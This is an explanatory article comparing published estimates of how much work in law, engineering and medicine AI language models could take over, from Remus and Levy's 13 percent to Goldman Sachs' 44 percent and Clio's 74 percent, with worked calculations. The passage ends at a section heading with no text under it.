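# How much professional work in engineering, law and medicine could AI language models replace?

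## Shares of tasks, shares of hours, and what "replace" can mean

Published estimates differ widely on how much professional work AI language models could take over, even within one profession. Estimates for law include 13 percent from a study of law firm invoices, 44 percent from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and 74 percent from the legal software company Clio. These numbers measure different things, so all three could be right.

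A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a passage continues by training on very large amounts of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can draft a contract, summarise a patient's history or write computer code. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built on such models, and recent versions can also operate other software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use as their benchmark a system that can reason, plan, search the public web and work in ordinary browser and office programs through the worker's own account. It has no special connection to an employer's internal data and no sensors or moving parts, so it cannot walk round a building site or feel a patient's abdomen.

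### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, an approach that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made popular in 2003. A new tool usually changes the time or cost of particular tasks rather than taking over a whole job, and its effect on the job is the sum of those changes. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2003 study's finding that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly through changes in the work people did within existing occupations.

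Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The August 2026 release of O*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 one-sentence statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. Lawyers' tasks include drafting and reviewing documents such as wills and leases, negotiating contracts and questioning witnesses, according to O*NET extracts reprinted by the careers site Virginia Career VIEW. Civil engineers' tasks include computing loads and water flow rates, inspecting project sites and estimating the cost of materials, according to the same site's *Civil Engineers*. For cardiologists, an earlier edition of *Task Statements* includes emergency care for cardiac arrest, answering patients' questions and calculating the area of a heart valve from the speed of the blood. O*NET also links its tasks to 2,087 more general activities,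 listed in its *DWA Reference*. Several occupations can share an activity, so a researcher can rate it once and apply the rating wherever it occurs.

Most of the information about the tasks comes from surveys of people who do the job. O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations and gives the importance, relevance and frequency of their tasks. A task is "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents call it relevant and its average importance reaches 3 on a five-point scale; all others are "supplemental". Presenting cases to judges and juries and writing legal briefs are both supplemental tasks for lawyers, probably because many lawyers never go to court.

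In the ratings, workers report how often they do a task, on a seven-step scale from yearly or less to hourly or more, but not how long it takes. A lawyer who answers e-mail every hour and writes one brief a month may still spend more of the month on the brief.

This gap matters because counting tasks and counting hours can lead to opposite conclusions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that AI could help with 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks, including treatment plans, records and referrals, but that those tasks fill only about 16 percent of their working time. For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, the share rises from 37 percent of tasks to 89 percent of time. The researchers estimated the time figures by having a language model rank each occupation's tasks by how long one instance takes, then solving for durations that fitted the ranking, the O*NET frequencies and a seven-hour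 day. When they asked small groups of workers in five occupations, including ten lawyers, to rank the same tasks, the two rankings agreed moderately well. That is enough agreement to trust whether the share rises or falls, but not the exact percentages.

### How lawyers, engineers and doctors charge

Law firms come closest to selling time. According to TaxProf Blog's *Will AI End the Billable Hour, Finally?*, their lawyers record work in six-minute units, and hourly billing remains the default at firms of every size. It also notes that commentators were predicting in 1993 that word processors would end hourly billing. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* reports that standard hourly rates account for 90 percent of legal spending.

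A percentage of billable hours is not necessarily the same percentage of a lawyer's working week. A billable hour is an hour of work that a professional records and charges to a client, which mostly excludes training, office administration and the search for new clients. Firms also write off part of what their lawyers record. According to Thomson Reuters, they realise an average of 85.6 percent of what associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level, record.

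Engineering consultancies charge for time less directly. US state transport departments often pay them their costs plus a fixed fee, with a price based on the amount and duration of work the two sides agree the job needs. They can also pay a lump sum for a defined piece of work. ACEC Research Institute's *Provision of Engineering Services on a Lump Sum Basis* (2024) draws on interviews by Virginia Tech researchers with 14 public clients and nine engineering firms. Some clients used lump sums for fewer than a tenth of their contracts and others for more than four fifths. The steps for setting a lump sum were often much the same as for a cost-plus-fee contract, so estimated hours can affect the price even when the invoice doesn't list them. *Consultant Compensation and Work Types* (2026), a directive from Louisiana's state transport department (DOTD), also allows agreed rates and a price per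 unit of work.

The form of contract decides who gains when a job takes less time. Under a cost-plus contract the client pays for fewer hours, while under a lump sum the firm keeps the difference, at least until the next negotiation. *Will AI change billing forever?*, an article from the American Institute of Architects, reports an executive of the engineering company AECOM as saying that clients increasingly raise the idea of moving towards fixed fees. Many engineers don't bill clients at all. Those who work for a manufacturer or a power company are salaried, as are most software developers, whose work researchers have measured better than that of any other branch of engineering.

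Doctors rarely charge by the hour. A practice or hospital typically bills for each visit or procedure, and the doctor's own pay is calculated differently. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey that excluded doctors in solo practice, salary made up an average of 58.2 percent of US doctors' pay and personal productivity 28.1 percent (Igwe 2026, *Physician compensation methods*). The productivity share averaged 40.8 percent for practice owners and 21.9 percent for employees. Employers measure productivity in patient encounters, billings or collections, or relative value units rather than hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RVUs surpass quality in physician bonuses*. Relative value units are points that a payment schedule assigns to each service, based partly on the time the service usually takes.

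"Billable hours" therefore fits medicine only loosely, and the nearest equivalent is a doctor's working time. A doctor who finishes the day's notes an hour early does not bill less. They use the hour to see another patient, do other work or go home earlier.

### Exposed, saved, replaced

Headlines about AI and jobs tend to run together four quantities that can differ by a factor of ten for the same worker.

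The share of tasks exposed is the fraction of an occupation's tasks that raters judge AI could do or speed up by a stated amount. Mouchel and colleagues follow a common rule, under which a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. The share of hours exposed uses the same ratings but weights each task by its time share, the fraction of the worker's hours that it takes up. Both shares describe what AI could do, and Mouchel and colleagues say explicitly that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a forecast of wages. Exposed tasks can also still need a good deal of human work, since a task that only just meets the rule takes a person half as long as before.

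Hours saved are the reduction in human time needed for the same output, after subtracting the time people spend instructing the AI and checking and correcting its output. Hours replaced are the hours people no longer work because AI does the work, after accounting for any growth in demand. Thomson Reuters gives the hypothetical example of a brief that took ten hours without AI and takes five with it. If the lawyer spends the other five hours on a second client's case, AI has saved five hours but replaced none.

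One identity connects exposure to hours saved:

share of hours saved = sum over tasks of (time share) × (fraction of cases in which the worker uses AI) × (net fraction of time saved per case)

"Net" means after subtracting the time spent instructing, checking and correcting. The last term is negative when repairing a bad draft takes longer than writing a good one from scratch.

Take an invented professional with ten tasks and a 40-hour week. AI could speed up six of the tasks, and those six take 16 hours, or 40 percent of the week. The professional uses AI in half the cases, which covers 8 of the 16 hours, and in those cases the work takes half as long. The saving is 4 hours:

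0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10

So 60 percent of the tasks and 40 percent of the hours are exposed, the professional saves 10 percent of the hours, and a headline could use any of these three figures.

The result depends heavily on the last two terms. If checking the AI's work takes back 2 of the 4 hours, the saving drops to 5 percent. If the professional uses AI in every case and still halves the time, it rises to 20 percent. Only a system used in every case, with no instruction or checking, would save the full 40 percent. The middle term also assumes that the cases people hand to AI are of average length. If the professional uses it mainly for short jobs, so that half the cases account for a quarter of the time, the saving is again 5 percent, but a survey of how often people use AI would not show the difference.

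Getting from hours saved to hours replaced takes one more step. If AI saves a share S of the hours for a given output, and the cheaper or faster service raises demand by a share D, then

share of hours replaced = 1 − (1 − S) × (1 + D)

If S is 10 percent and D is 5 percent, people work 5.5 percent fewer hours than they would have without AI. If D is about 11 percent, the two are equal. Nobody can observe how many hours people would have worked without AI, so raw totals can mislead. Thomson Reuters found that billable hours at the average US law firm grew by 1.9 percent in 2025, while firms' technology spending rose by 9.7 percent and the number of lawyers by 2.9 percent. It attributes the growth in demand largely to tariffs, trade disputes and regulatory upheaval. Hours might have grown even faster without AI, so the increase doesn't show that AI replaced no work.

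Engineering firms have even more unmet work that could absorb the time AI saves. Bates (2026), in *Engineering Firms Have More Work Than People*, reports a median backlog of about 11 months and a third of firms turning work away for lack of staff. He concludes that AI is adding capacity and is not mainly a way to cut staff. Bates writes for the research arm of the firms' trade association, which has reason to prefer that reading, but the long backlog makes it plausible for now. If the backlog runs out, the same saving per job would start to reduce the hours people work.

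Researchers have four main kinds of evidence on these quantities. In ratings, people or language models judge which tasks AI could do or speed up. In tests of finished work, experts compare an AI's work with a professional's work from the same brief. Usage records from AI companies show which tasks people bring to the models and how often, which is evidence about the middle term of the identity. Time measurements from experiments, time sheets and software logs are evidence about the last term.

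## Law firm invoices, 2012 to 2015: an estimate of 13 percent

The lowest of the three figures for law is also the oldest, and it started from hours that law firms had billed. It comes from *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), by Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, one of the three economists behind the 2003 study of tasks. Predictions that junior lawyers' jobs would disappear had become common after a 2011 New York Times headline about cheap software replacing "armies of expensive lawyers". Remus and Levy wanted to check this claim, and objected that people were making it without knowing how much time junior lawyers spent on the work that software was expected to take over.

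The first version of the paper dates from December 2015, almost seven years before ChatGPT, according to Murphy in Legal News. The software it covered could sort documents, search for cases and fill in templates, so the 13 percent estimate applies to the technology of that time. The paper's data on lawyers' time are less outdated.

### What the invoices recorded

The data came from Sky Analytics, a consultancy that checked law firms' invoices for corporate clients. The 2014 invoices alone totaled $2.31 billion. Each entry covered a small amount of a lawyer's time and carried one of 114 standard billing codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 tasks.

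At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, legal analysis and strategy took 28.5 percent of billed hours between 2012 and early 2015. Court appearances and preparation took 13.9 percent, and legal writing, meaning briefs and memos about what the law is and how it applies, took 11.4 percent. Document review, the subject of the 2011 headline, took only 4.1 percent. It involves reading through a client's files to find the ones that the other side in a lawsuit is entitled to see.

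The timing suggests that software was not the reason review took up so few hours. Firms made little use of the software until a federal judge approved it in 2012, and review was already only 6 percent of hours in the largest firms' invoices that year. Remus and Levy think clients had already moved the work to cheaper contract lawyers, whose hours are not in the data.

The codes are a rough guide to what lawyers did, because lawyers have considerable discretion in choosing them and the partner in charge may revise the entries before the client sees the bill. A research director at a large firm told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for many hours of legal research, so partners may move that time to "analysis and strategy" or leave it unbilled. That probably helps explain why research appears as 0.5 percent of hours.

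The invoices also leave out solo practitioners, who were about 40 percent of practising lawyers, and all unbilled time. They cover lawyers at firms that work for companies. A solo lawyer who handles divorces and wills may divide the week quite differently.

### From time shares to 13 percent

Remus and Levy judged how far existing or near-term software could reduce the lawyer's time on each of the 13 tasks. They call these "eyeball" classifications. They assumed that software would save 85 percent of the time spent on document review. For five tasks with a sizeable routine component, they assumed a saving of 19 percent: analysis and strategy, drafting documents such as contracts and wills, legal research, due diligence (checking a company before a deal) and case administration. They assumed 5 percent for the other seven.

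With the time shares for the largest firms, the sum is

(4.1 × 0.85) + (39.7 × 0.19) + (56.0 × 0.05) = 3.5 + 7.5 + 2.8 = 13.8

The paper reports 13 percent, which the rounded shares don't reproduce exactly. The same sum for the smaller firms in the data is 13.5 percent.

The estimated saving of 13 percent in lawyers' hours assumes that every firm adopts all the software at once. Because law firms are slow to adopt technology, Remus and Levy spread the saving over five years, which reduces demand for lawyers' hours by 2.5 percent a year. They did not consider this small, because output per hour across American business had been growing by slightly less than 1.5 percent a year.

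None of the three reduction factors comes from a measurement of lawyers. The 85 percent is an assumption, set high to avoid underestimating the software's effect.

The 19 percent comes from a study by David Autor and colleagues of a large bank's "exceptions" department, which dealt with problem cheques such as those drawn on closed accounts. Staff had searched through boxes of paper for individual cheques. When the bank switched to digital images and reorganised the work, the number of people needed for the same volume fell from 650 to 470, or 28 percent. Remus and Levy credited two thirds of that fall to the images, which gives 19 percent.

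The 5 percent comes from a study of electronic medical records in 42 medical practices over three years. Practices whose use of the records was one standard deviation higher got 5 percent more output from each clinician's working day. The gain came from handing some services to physicians' assistants, which let doctors see more patients.

So the time shares are based on rough evidence, but the reduction factors are judgements. The reliance on judgement matters most for legal analysis and strategy, which supplies 5.4 of the 13.8 points. The factor applied to it describes the time a bank saved when it no longer had to search boxes for cheques.

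### The case that unstructured work would resist

Remus and Levy based their groupings on the argument that a computer carries out instructions, so it can automate a task only if somebody can model the lawyer's thinking as a set of instructions. A programmer can write some of these instructions as explicit rules. Others come from machine learning, in which a statistical model finds the pattern in past examples. In both cases the task must have an underlying structure, and a statistical model has trouble with situations that differ much from the examples it learned from.

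Document review passes this test. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, the software learns which features go with relevance, and it then ranks the remaining hundreds of thousands by how likely they are to be relevant. Writing a brief fails the test, in their view, because a lawyer has to work out which law governs the case and which facts matter together, since each depends on the other, and the same precedent can support either side. They considered a lawyer's use of precedent "currently impossible" to model. They also doubted that software could interpret a client's letter that relied on common sense.

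Language models have overturned this argument for written work. They learn from very large amounts of general text and don't need labelled examples for each legal task. Given the documents and a plain request, a current model will write the analysis section of a brief, argue the opposite side from the same cases or explain the request in a client's rambling letter. Remus and Levy also expected lawyers to keep deciding what to search for, but current systems plan and revise their own searches. Judging how good the results are requires tests of finished work. One weakness was already well known by 2023. *A.I. Is Coming for Lawyers, Again* (Lohr, 2023) mentions that the models tend to invent legal citations, and a lawyer who has to check every citation loses part of the time saved.

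Their argument is stronger for work done in person. A program working through a browser and office software can't watch a witness's face during questioning or spend hours earning a defendant's trust. Court work also faces a legal barrier, because the rules against practising law without a licence are strictest there.

Remus and Levy were looking roughly a decade ahead, and they conceded that their approach could underestimate radical innovation. They added that people who predict such innovation should explain their reasoning, which was a reasonable demand in 2017.

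### The same hours with newer software

Since the weakness lies in the reduction factors, the rerun below keeps the time shares and changes the factors. It is an illustration and not a finding. It keeps the 85 percent saving on document review and halves the time for the six other tasks that are largely reading and writing, which matches the usual threshold for exposure. The saving on all other tasks stays at 5 percent.

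| Task | Share of billed hours | Remus and Levy's reduction | Points saved | Reduction in the rerun | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 | 85% | 3.5 |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 19% | 5.4 | 50% | 14.3 |
| Drafting, research, due diligence, case administration | 11.2% | 19% | 2.1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | 5% | 0.6 | 50% | 5.7 |
| Court work, advice, fact investigation, negotiation, other communication, document management | 44.6% | 5% | 2.2 | 5% | 2.2 |
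| Total | 99.8% | | 13.8 | | 31.3 |

The total rises from about 14 percent to about 31 percent, with no change in how lawyers spend their time. The total is 34 percent for the smaller firms, which bill more hours of legal writing.

Nearly half of the new total comes from analysis and strategy, the vaguest of the 13 categories. An hour billed to it might be spent reading case law, which a model can speed up a great deal, or might be a partner's time thinking about whether to settle. If that category alone goes back to 19 percent, the total drops to about 22 percent. The rerun also assumes that lawyers use AI whenever they do one of the six tasks, and that the halving already allows for checking. If they use it for only half of that work, the total is about 18 percent.

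The time shares also suggest a rough ceiling. Document review and the six halved tasks take up 55 percent of billed hours at the largest firms, so a much higher estimate for these firms would require AI to also take over a good part of court work, interviews, advice or negotiation. The ceiling is only rough because the court category includes preparation, some of which is surely paperwork.

The choice of factors also affects how the savings differ by seniority. Remus and Levy broke the hours down by seniority, and their own factors give a saving of about 17 percent for associates in their first two years and 12 percent for partners. The gap comes from document review, which took 8.5 percent of the juniors' hours and 1.1 percent of the partners'. Under the rerun's assumptions, the savings are nearly equal, at 32 percent for the juniors and 30 percent for the partners, because partners spend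 more of their time on analysis and strategy. A firm might still hire fewer juniors, since it could give the remaining work to whomever it liked.

### Constant volume, constant quality

The calculation assumes a fixed amount of legal work, so it treats hours saved as hours replaced. It also assumes that lawyers use software to work faster rather than to produce better work. Finally, it assumes that none of the effect had already happened, although some firms had been using document review software since 2012.

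Remus and Levy defended their assumption that the volume of legal work would stay fixed as realistic for the time. Billings at large American firms had barely grown since 2010, and the inflation-adjusted value of legal services had been shrinking slightly while the number of lawyers rose. They expected the assumption to fail in the long run, partly because, by many estimates, more than three quarters of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet. They calculated that growth of 2.5 percent a year in legal work would cancel the effect of the software. According to Lohr, employment in law grew faster than the American workforce as a whole. That is evidence against the predictions of mass displacement, but only weak evidence about the 13 percent, which is an estimate of hours per unit of work.

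### McKinsey's 23 percent and Frey and Osborne's probabilities

The best-known rival figure came from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that technology could automate 23 percent of a lawyer's job. Lohr reported the estimate in an earlier article (2017), but it comes from the institute's 2016 interactive chart, *Automation potential and wages for US jobs*, which covers more than 750 occupations. Legal IT Insider's *How much of what lawyers do can be automated?* took the figure from the chart, along with 23 percent for surgeons and 69 percent for paralegals. MIT Technology Review's *Lawyer-Bots Are Shaking Up Jobs* gives 22 percent for lawyers, a negligible difference.

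McKinsey broke each occupation into activities, twelve of them for lawyers, and assessed which human capabilities each activity needed and whether technology could supply them. It included technology still being tested in a laboratory. Its 23 percent is therefore a technical potential, the share of working time that machines could take over if everyone adopted them, and is likely to be higher than an estimate of time saved with software that firms could already buy.

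The two teams also disagreed about how much legal work is routine. McKinsey thought only 4 percent of work activities across the US economy required creativity at the level of an average person, while Remus and Levy saw creativity and emotional judgement throughout a lawyer's day. McKinsey hadn't published its ratings for individual legal tasks when Legal IT Insider compared the two studies, so readers couldn't trace the ten-point gap to particular tasks. McKinsey has since raised its estimates, and its *Agents, robots, and us* puts the technical potential for automation at about 57 percent of all US work hours.

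*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) instead estimated the probability that computers could take over an entire occupation. The estimates were low for all three professions. They were 3.5 percent for lawyers and 0.4 percent for physicians and surgeons. Among engineers, they were 1.1 percent for mechanical, 1.9 percent for civil and 10 percent for electrical, and the estimate for developers of application software was 4.2 percent.

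These probabilities can't be converted into shares of hours. An occupation could lose half its hours to software and still have almost no chance of full automation if the other half needed a person. Frey and Osborne say they don't capture changes within an occupation, and they give no date for automation.

The low scores also partly reflect the prior beliefs of machine-learning researchers, who labelled 70 of the study's 702 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model trained on those labels then scored all 702. Lawyers, physicians, civil engineers and electrical engineers were among the 70, labelled "not computerisable". The model sometimes departed from its labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that restaurant servers, labelled as safe, received a 94 percent probability of automation, while judicial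 law clerks, labelled as automatable, received 41 percent.

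## Goldman Sachs, 2023: 44 percent of legal work, 37 of engineering, 28 of medicine

The most widely repeated figures for all three professions come from one Goldman Sachs report. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of current work tasks in the United States. The share was 44 percent for legal occupations, 37 percent for architecture and engineering, and 28 percent for healthcare practitioners. Office and administrative support had the highest share, at 46 percent, and building cleaning had the lowest, at 1 percent.

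The economists calculated the figures for occupations as a step towards a forecast of economic growth. They applied one set of rules to O*NET's ratings of more than 900 occupations and averaged the results by group, without studying lawyers, engineers or doctors in particular.

The groups are broad. The legal blog 3 Geeks traced them to O*NET's "job families". The legal family includes judges, mediators, paralegals and title examiners as well as lawyers. Healthcare practitioners include pharmacists, technicians and nurses, who far outnumber doctors, so the 28 percent is not really an estimate for doctors. Software developers are in a separate computer and mathematical group, which scored 29 percent.

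### From 13 activities to a percentage

Besides its detailed task statements, O*NET rates every occupation on a short list of broad work activities, such as "getting information". Hatzius and colleagues count 39 of these activities, though 3 Geeks finds 41 in the database. After reviewing earlier studies of possible uses of generative AI, the economists classified 13 as open to automation. Most of the 13 involve handling information, such as processing it, recording it or checking it against a standard, and the others include scheduling, planning and administration. The economists treated the remaining activities as not open to automation, including creative thinking, solving problems, advising people, negotiating, using computers and drafting technical designs.

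They then assumed, for the baseline estimate, that AI can work up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale, which rates how difficult each activity is in a given occupation. For analysing data, a level-4 example is working out the interest cost of financing a new building, and a level-6 example is analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital. For checking compliance with standards, a level-4 example is judging a complicated insurance claim, and a level-6 example is ruling in court on a complicated motion.

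For each occupation, the economists averaged across the essential activities, weighting them by importance and complexity. They did not weight activities by the time spent on them, which later studies tried to do. Finally, they assumed that AI could automate none of the work, including paperwork, in occupations where people spend a significant share of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. The effects of this assumption look uneven, since construction scored 6 percent while farming, fishing and forestry scored 28 percent, the same as healthcare practitioners.

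This example applies the steps to an invented professional with five activities. The economists did not publish their weighting formula, so the example weights each activity by multiplying its importance by its level.

| Activity | Among the 13? | Importance (1 to 5) | Level (1 to 7) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Yes | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Recording information | Yes | 4 | 3 | 12 |
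| Checking compliance with standards | Yes | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Advising clients | No | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Negotiating | No | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | | | 100 |

If AI can work up to level 4, the first two activities count and the professional's job is 32 percent exposed. At level 6 the compliance work counts too, and the figure rises to 56 percent. That is the maximum however good AI becomes, because the other two activities are not among the 13. Hours worked don't affect the figures, so the baseline is 32 percent whether negotiating takes three hours a week or thirty.

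### Lawyers' actual ratings

3 Geeks looked up the O*NET levels for lawyers, and they are hard to reconcile with the published method. Ten of the 13 activities are above level 4, including getting information at 5.92 and checking compliance at 5.86. Only monitoring, administration and estimating quantities are below it. If AI could do just those three, it could do 7.7 percent of the 39 activities. Counting all of the 13 that are below level 5 gives 17.9 percent, and counting all 13 gives only a third.

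These counts are not a better estimate than Goldman's, because they give every activity equal weight, including physical ones such as operating vehicles that have little to do with being a lawyer. Goldman averaged only the essential activities and weighted them by importance, which must raise the share for reading and writing. Even so, monitoring, administration and estimating quantities seem unlikely to make up 44 percent of a lawyer's job.

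The formula is unpublished, so this is a guess, but it more likely gives AI partial credit for harder activities, up to level 4. On that basis, the lawyers' levels would give AI credit for about 83 percent of the 13 activities. To produce a figure of 44 percent, those activities would have to make up about 53 percent of the weighted job, which is plausible for lawyers.

3 Geeks also objects that the ratings for lawyers come from a survey of only 31 people. An average of 31 answers on a seven-point scale is probably accurate to within about half a point. That is accurate enough to show that lawyers' research is demanding, but not to show whether scheduling (4.09) or keeping records (4.12) is above or below the limit. The choice of the 13 activities is a bigger source of uncertainty, and a larger survey would not reduce it.

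### What a more capable AI adds

Hatzius and colleagues also calculated the exposed share of all US work under other assumptions.

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | 14% |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% |
| Baseline | 25% |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% |
| Much more powerful AI | 27% |
| AI combined with robotics to automate physical tasks | 35% |

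In the growth forecast, "much less powerful" means AI that can do tasks up to level 2, and "much more powerful" means up to level 6. If the labels mean the same here, raising the limit from level 2 to 4 adds 11 points, and raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 2.

The list of 13 activities explains most of this. Many jobs need them only at low or middling levels, so assuming AI at level 4 already produces nearly the highest total the list allows. The rest of the economy's work is in activities that are not on the list or occupations set to zero, and assuming more capable AI doesn't change either. Only the scenario that drops the exclusion of physical work raises the total much above the baseline. The method therefore can't measure most of the progress in AI since 2023, and a figure of 25 percent in 2026 doesn't mean that the technology hasn't improved.

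The problem is easiest to see in software. Hatzius and colleagues mention that generative AI can write code, but the 13 activities don't include using computers, and the examples given for them include explaining and translating code but not writing it. The computer and mathematical group was estimated at 29 percent, below the 33 percent for community and social service, which includes social workers and clergy. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) puts computer programmers among the workers most at risk of displacement and clergy among those least at risk. Displacement is a different measure from exposure, but the 2023 ranking still looks wrong for programmers.

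The appendix to the 2023 report gives a level-6 example for each of the 13 activities. Judging by their general abilities, current models can do about nine of them if they have the documents and data:

- studying international tax law
- compiling data for a complex scientific report
- analysing costs across all US hospitals
- learning about a fast-changing technology
- scheduling a conference with parallel sessions
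- planning several tasks months ahead
- maintaining information on satellite use
- explaining a complex physics experiment to the public
- estimating the size of mineral deposits under the oceans from existing surveys

The other four require more than a language model. Finding out how a virus reacts to a new drug takes a laboratory, and checking on a patient in critical care takes instruments or a person at the bedside. A model can draft a ruling on a complicated motion, but only a judge can issue it. Serving as benefits director of a large company is a whole job, with responsibility for other people's decisions.

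O*NET's scale rates activities by how difficult they are for people, which differs from how difficult they are for AI. Testing a car's transmission is a level-2 example and testing electrical circuits is level 4, so the baseline assumes that AI can do both. A language model can't physically perform either test, although it can explain the physics experiment at level 6. Goldman's method therefore overstates what language models can do in some activities and leaves out much of what they can do in others.

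### The 50 percent rule

To estimate the effect on jobs, Hatzius and colleagues added a second rule "for illustration". They assumed that AI was likely to replace a job if at least 50 percent of its weighted tasks were exposed, more likely to assist the worker if 10 to 49 percent were, and would have no effect below 10 percent. By this rule, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, assist 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected.

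A group's average exposure therefore doesn't show how many of its workers the rule counts as replaced. Suppose a group has two occupations of equal size. If they are 40 and 48 percent exposed, the average is 44 percent and the rule counts nobody as replaced. If they are 30 and 58 percent exposed, the average is the same, but the rule counts half the workers as replaced.

The threshold probably also has a large effect on the growth forecast. In the scenario with much more powerful AI, the exposed share rises by only 2 points, but the predicted boost to annual productivity growth nearly doubles, from 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points. A likely reason is that many occupations are just below the 50 percent threshold in the baseline, and a small increase pushes them above it.

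A job won't necessarily disappear when half its tasks are exposed to AI. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher interviewed in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, argues that the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the routes, and the number of drivers rose while their wages fell. Spell checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders doing harder and better-paid work. The percentage of tasks exposed doesn't distinguish these two cases, so for lawyers it also matters whether AI takes over the filing or the legal argument.

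### How 44 percent of tasks became 44 percent of jobs

Newspapers and websites soon differed on what the 44 percent referred to. 3 Geeks collected several versions. Law.com wrote that AI could automate 44 percent of legal tasks, while the Observer wrote that it could replace 44 percent of legal positions and 37 percent of engineering jobs. Lohr described the figure in the New York Times as 44 percent of legal work.

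Law.com's version is closest to the original. The Observer's implies that 44 percent of people in legal occupations would lose their jobs, and a reader could easily take "legal work" to mean hours worked.

Goldman's own wording added to the confusion. The 2023 report's text refers to "current work tasks", but the chart with the 44 percent is labelled as a share of "industry employment". Another chart sets Goldman's 25 percent beside Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as if both measured the same thing, although the 47 percent is about whole occupations. The report's other famous figure, 300 million jobs worldwide, is the "equivalent" of that many full-time jobs, calculated by adding up the exposed parts of many more jobs. Goldman dropped this qualification in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) and wrote that 300 million jobs are exposed.

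The same 2026 article also changed the unit of the 25 percent, stating that AI could automate tasks that account for a quarter of "all work hours". *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) reports the same wording from a Goldman paper that January. The 2023 calculation did not use hours, and neither account mentions a new measurement of time. Unless Goldman made one without describing it, the figure is still a share of tasks weighted by importance and complexity. Clio's 74 percent for law comes from a later reuse of Goldman's approach.

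### Goldman's estimates of displaced workers

In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), Joseph Briggs, one of the 2023 report's two main authors, said there was a "very positive correlation" between the report's exposure scores and which sectors were using AI. This is some evidence that the scores rank sectors sensibly, but it doesn't test whether the percentages are accurate. Briggs found no meaningful correlation with unemployment, layoffs, pay or hours worked. Only about 9 percent of US companies were using AI in regular production at the time, so he did not expect much effect yet.

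In August 2025 Goldman Sachs published two estimates of job losses, both far below 25 percent. If companies across the economy adopted the existing uses of AI and cut staff in proportion to the efficiency gained, 2.5 percent of US employment would be at risk. If AI came into wide use over the longer term, 6 to 7 percent of workers would lose their current jobs, or 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong expected most of them to find new ones.

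For that report, the economists also rated more than 800 occupations on how repetitive their tasks are, how much harm a mistake would do, how closely the tasks are connected, and how valuable the exposed tasks are compared with the worker's wage. Legal assistants were among the most at risk, and radiologists and pharmacists were among the least. Goldman did not publish displacement percentages for lawyers, doctors or engineers, so the earlier 44, 28 and 37 percent cannot be compared directly with a later figure.

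In June 2026 Goldman raised its estimate to about 9 percent of US workers, or 15 million people over ten years. The increase came from a change of method, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. The earlier estimate used the number of people unemployed, which misses anyone who loses a job and quickly finds another. The new one counts people leaving their jobs. In past episodes, each 1 percent rise in productivity from new technology increased job losses by 0.5 to 0.6 percent over the next two years. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent in total, so the upper figure gives

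15 × 0.6 = 9 percent

The estimate of 6 to 7 percent also assumed the 15 percent, so the increase does not reflect a reassessment of what AI can do. Briggs said in 2025 that the analysis left out artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that also speeds up innovation, and that such AI would probably displace more workers.

By October 2026 Goldman put the share of workers AI would displace at up to 9 percent, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 percent. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Briggs expects the losses to be concentrated in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs has held steady while the economy grew and fallen sharply in downturns. A few years of stable employment would therefore be weak evidence that AI will not displace many workers.

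The effects Goldman has measured so far are much smaller than its forecasts. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, after allowing for jobs that AI helped create. That adds up to a little over 0.1 percent of American workers in a year. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a later analysis by Dong that found the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Of the professions considered here, only software engineering is clearly in that group.

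## Clio's seven million time entries: an estimate of 74 percent

Goldman's 44 percent for law does not account for how long each activity takes. Clio had the data to correct this because lawyers use its practice-management software to record their time and bill clients. *AI Is Disrupting the Legal Industry*, the first chapter of Clio's 2024 Legal Trends Report, estimates that AI could automate 74 percent of law firms' hourly billable work. This is the best-known estimate stated directly in billable hours. The same study gives 57 percent for lawyers alone, and Clio's other figures imply about 60 percent for whole firms, not 74.

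### How Clio scored the work

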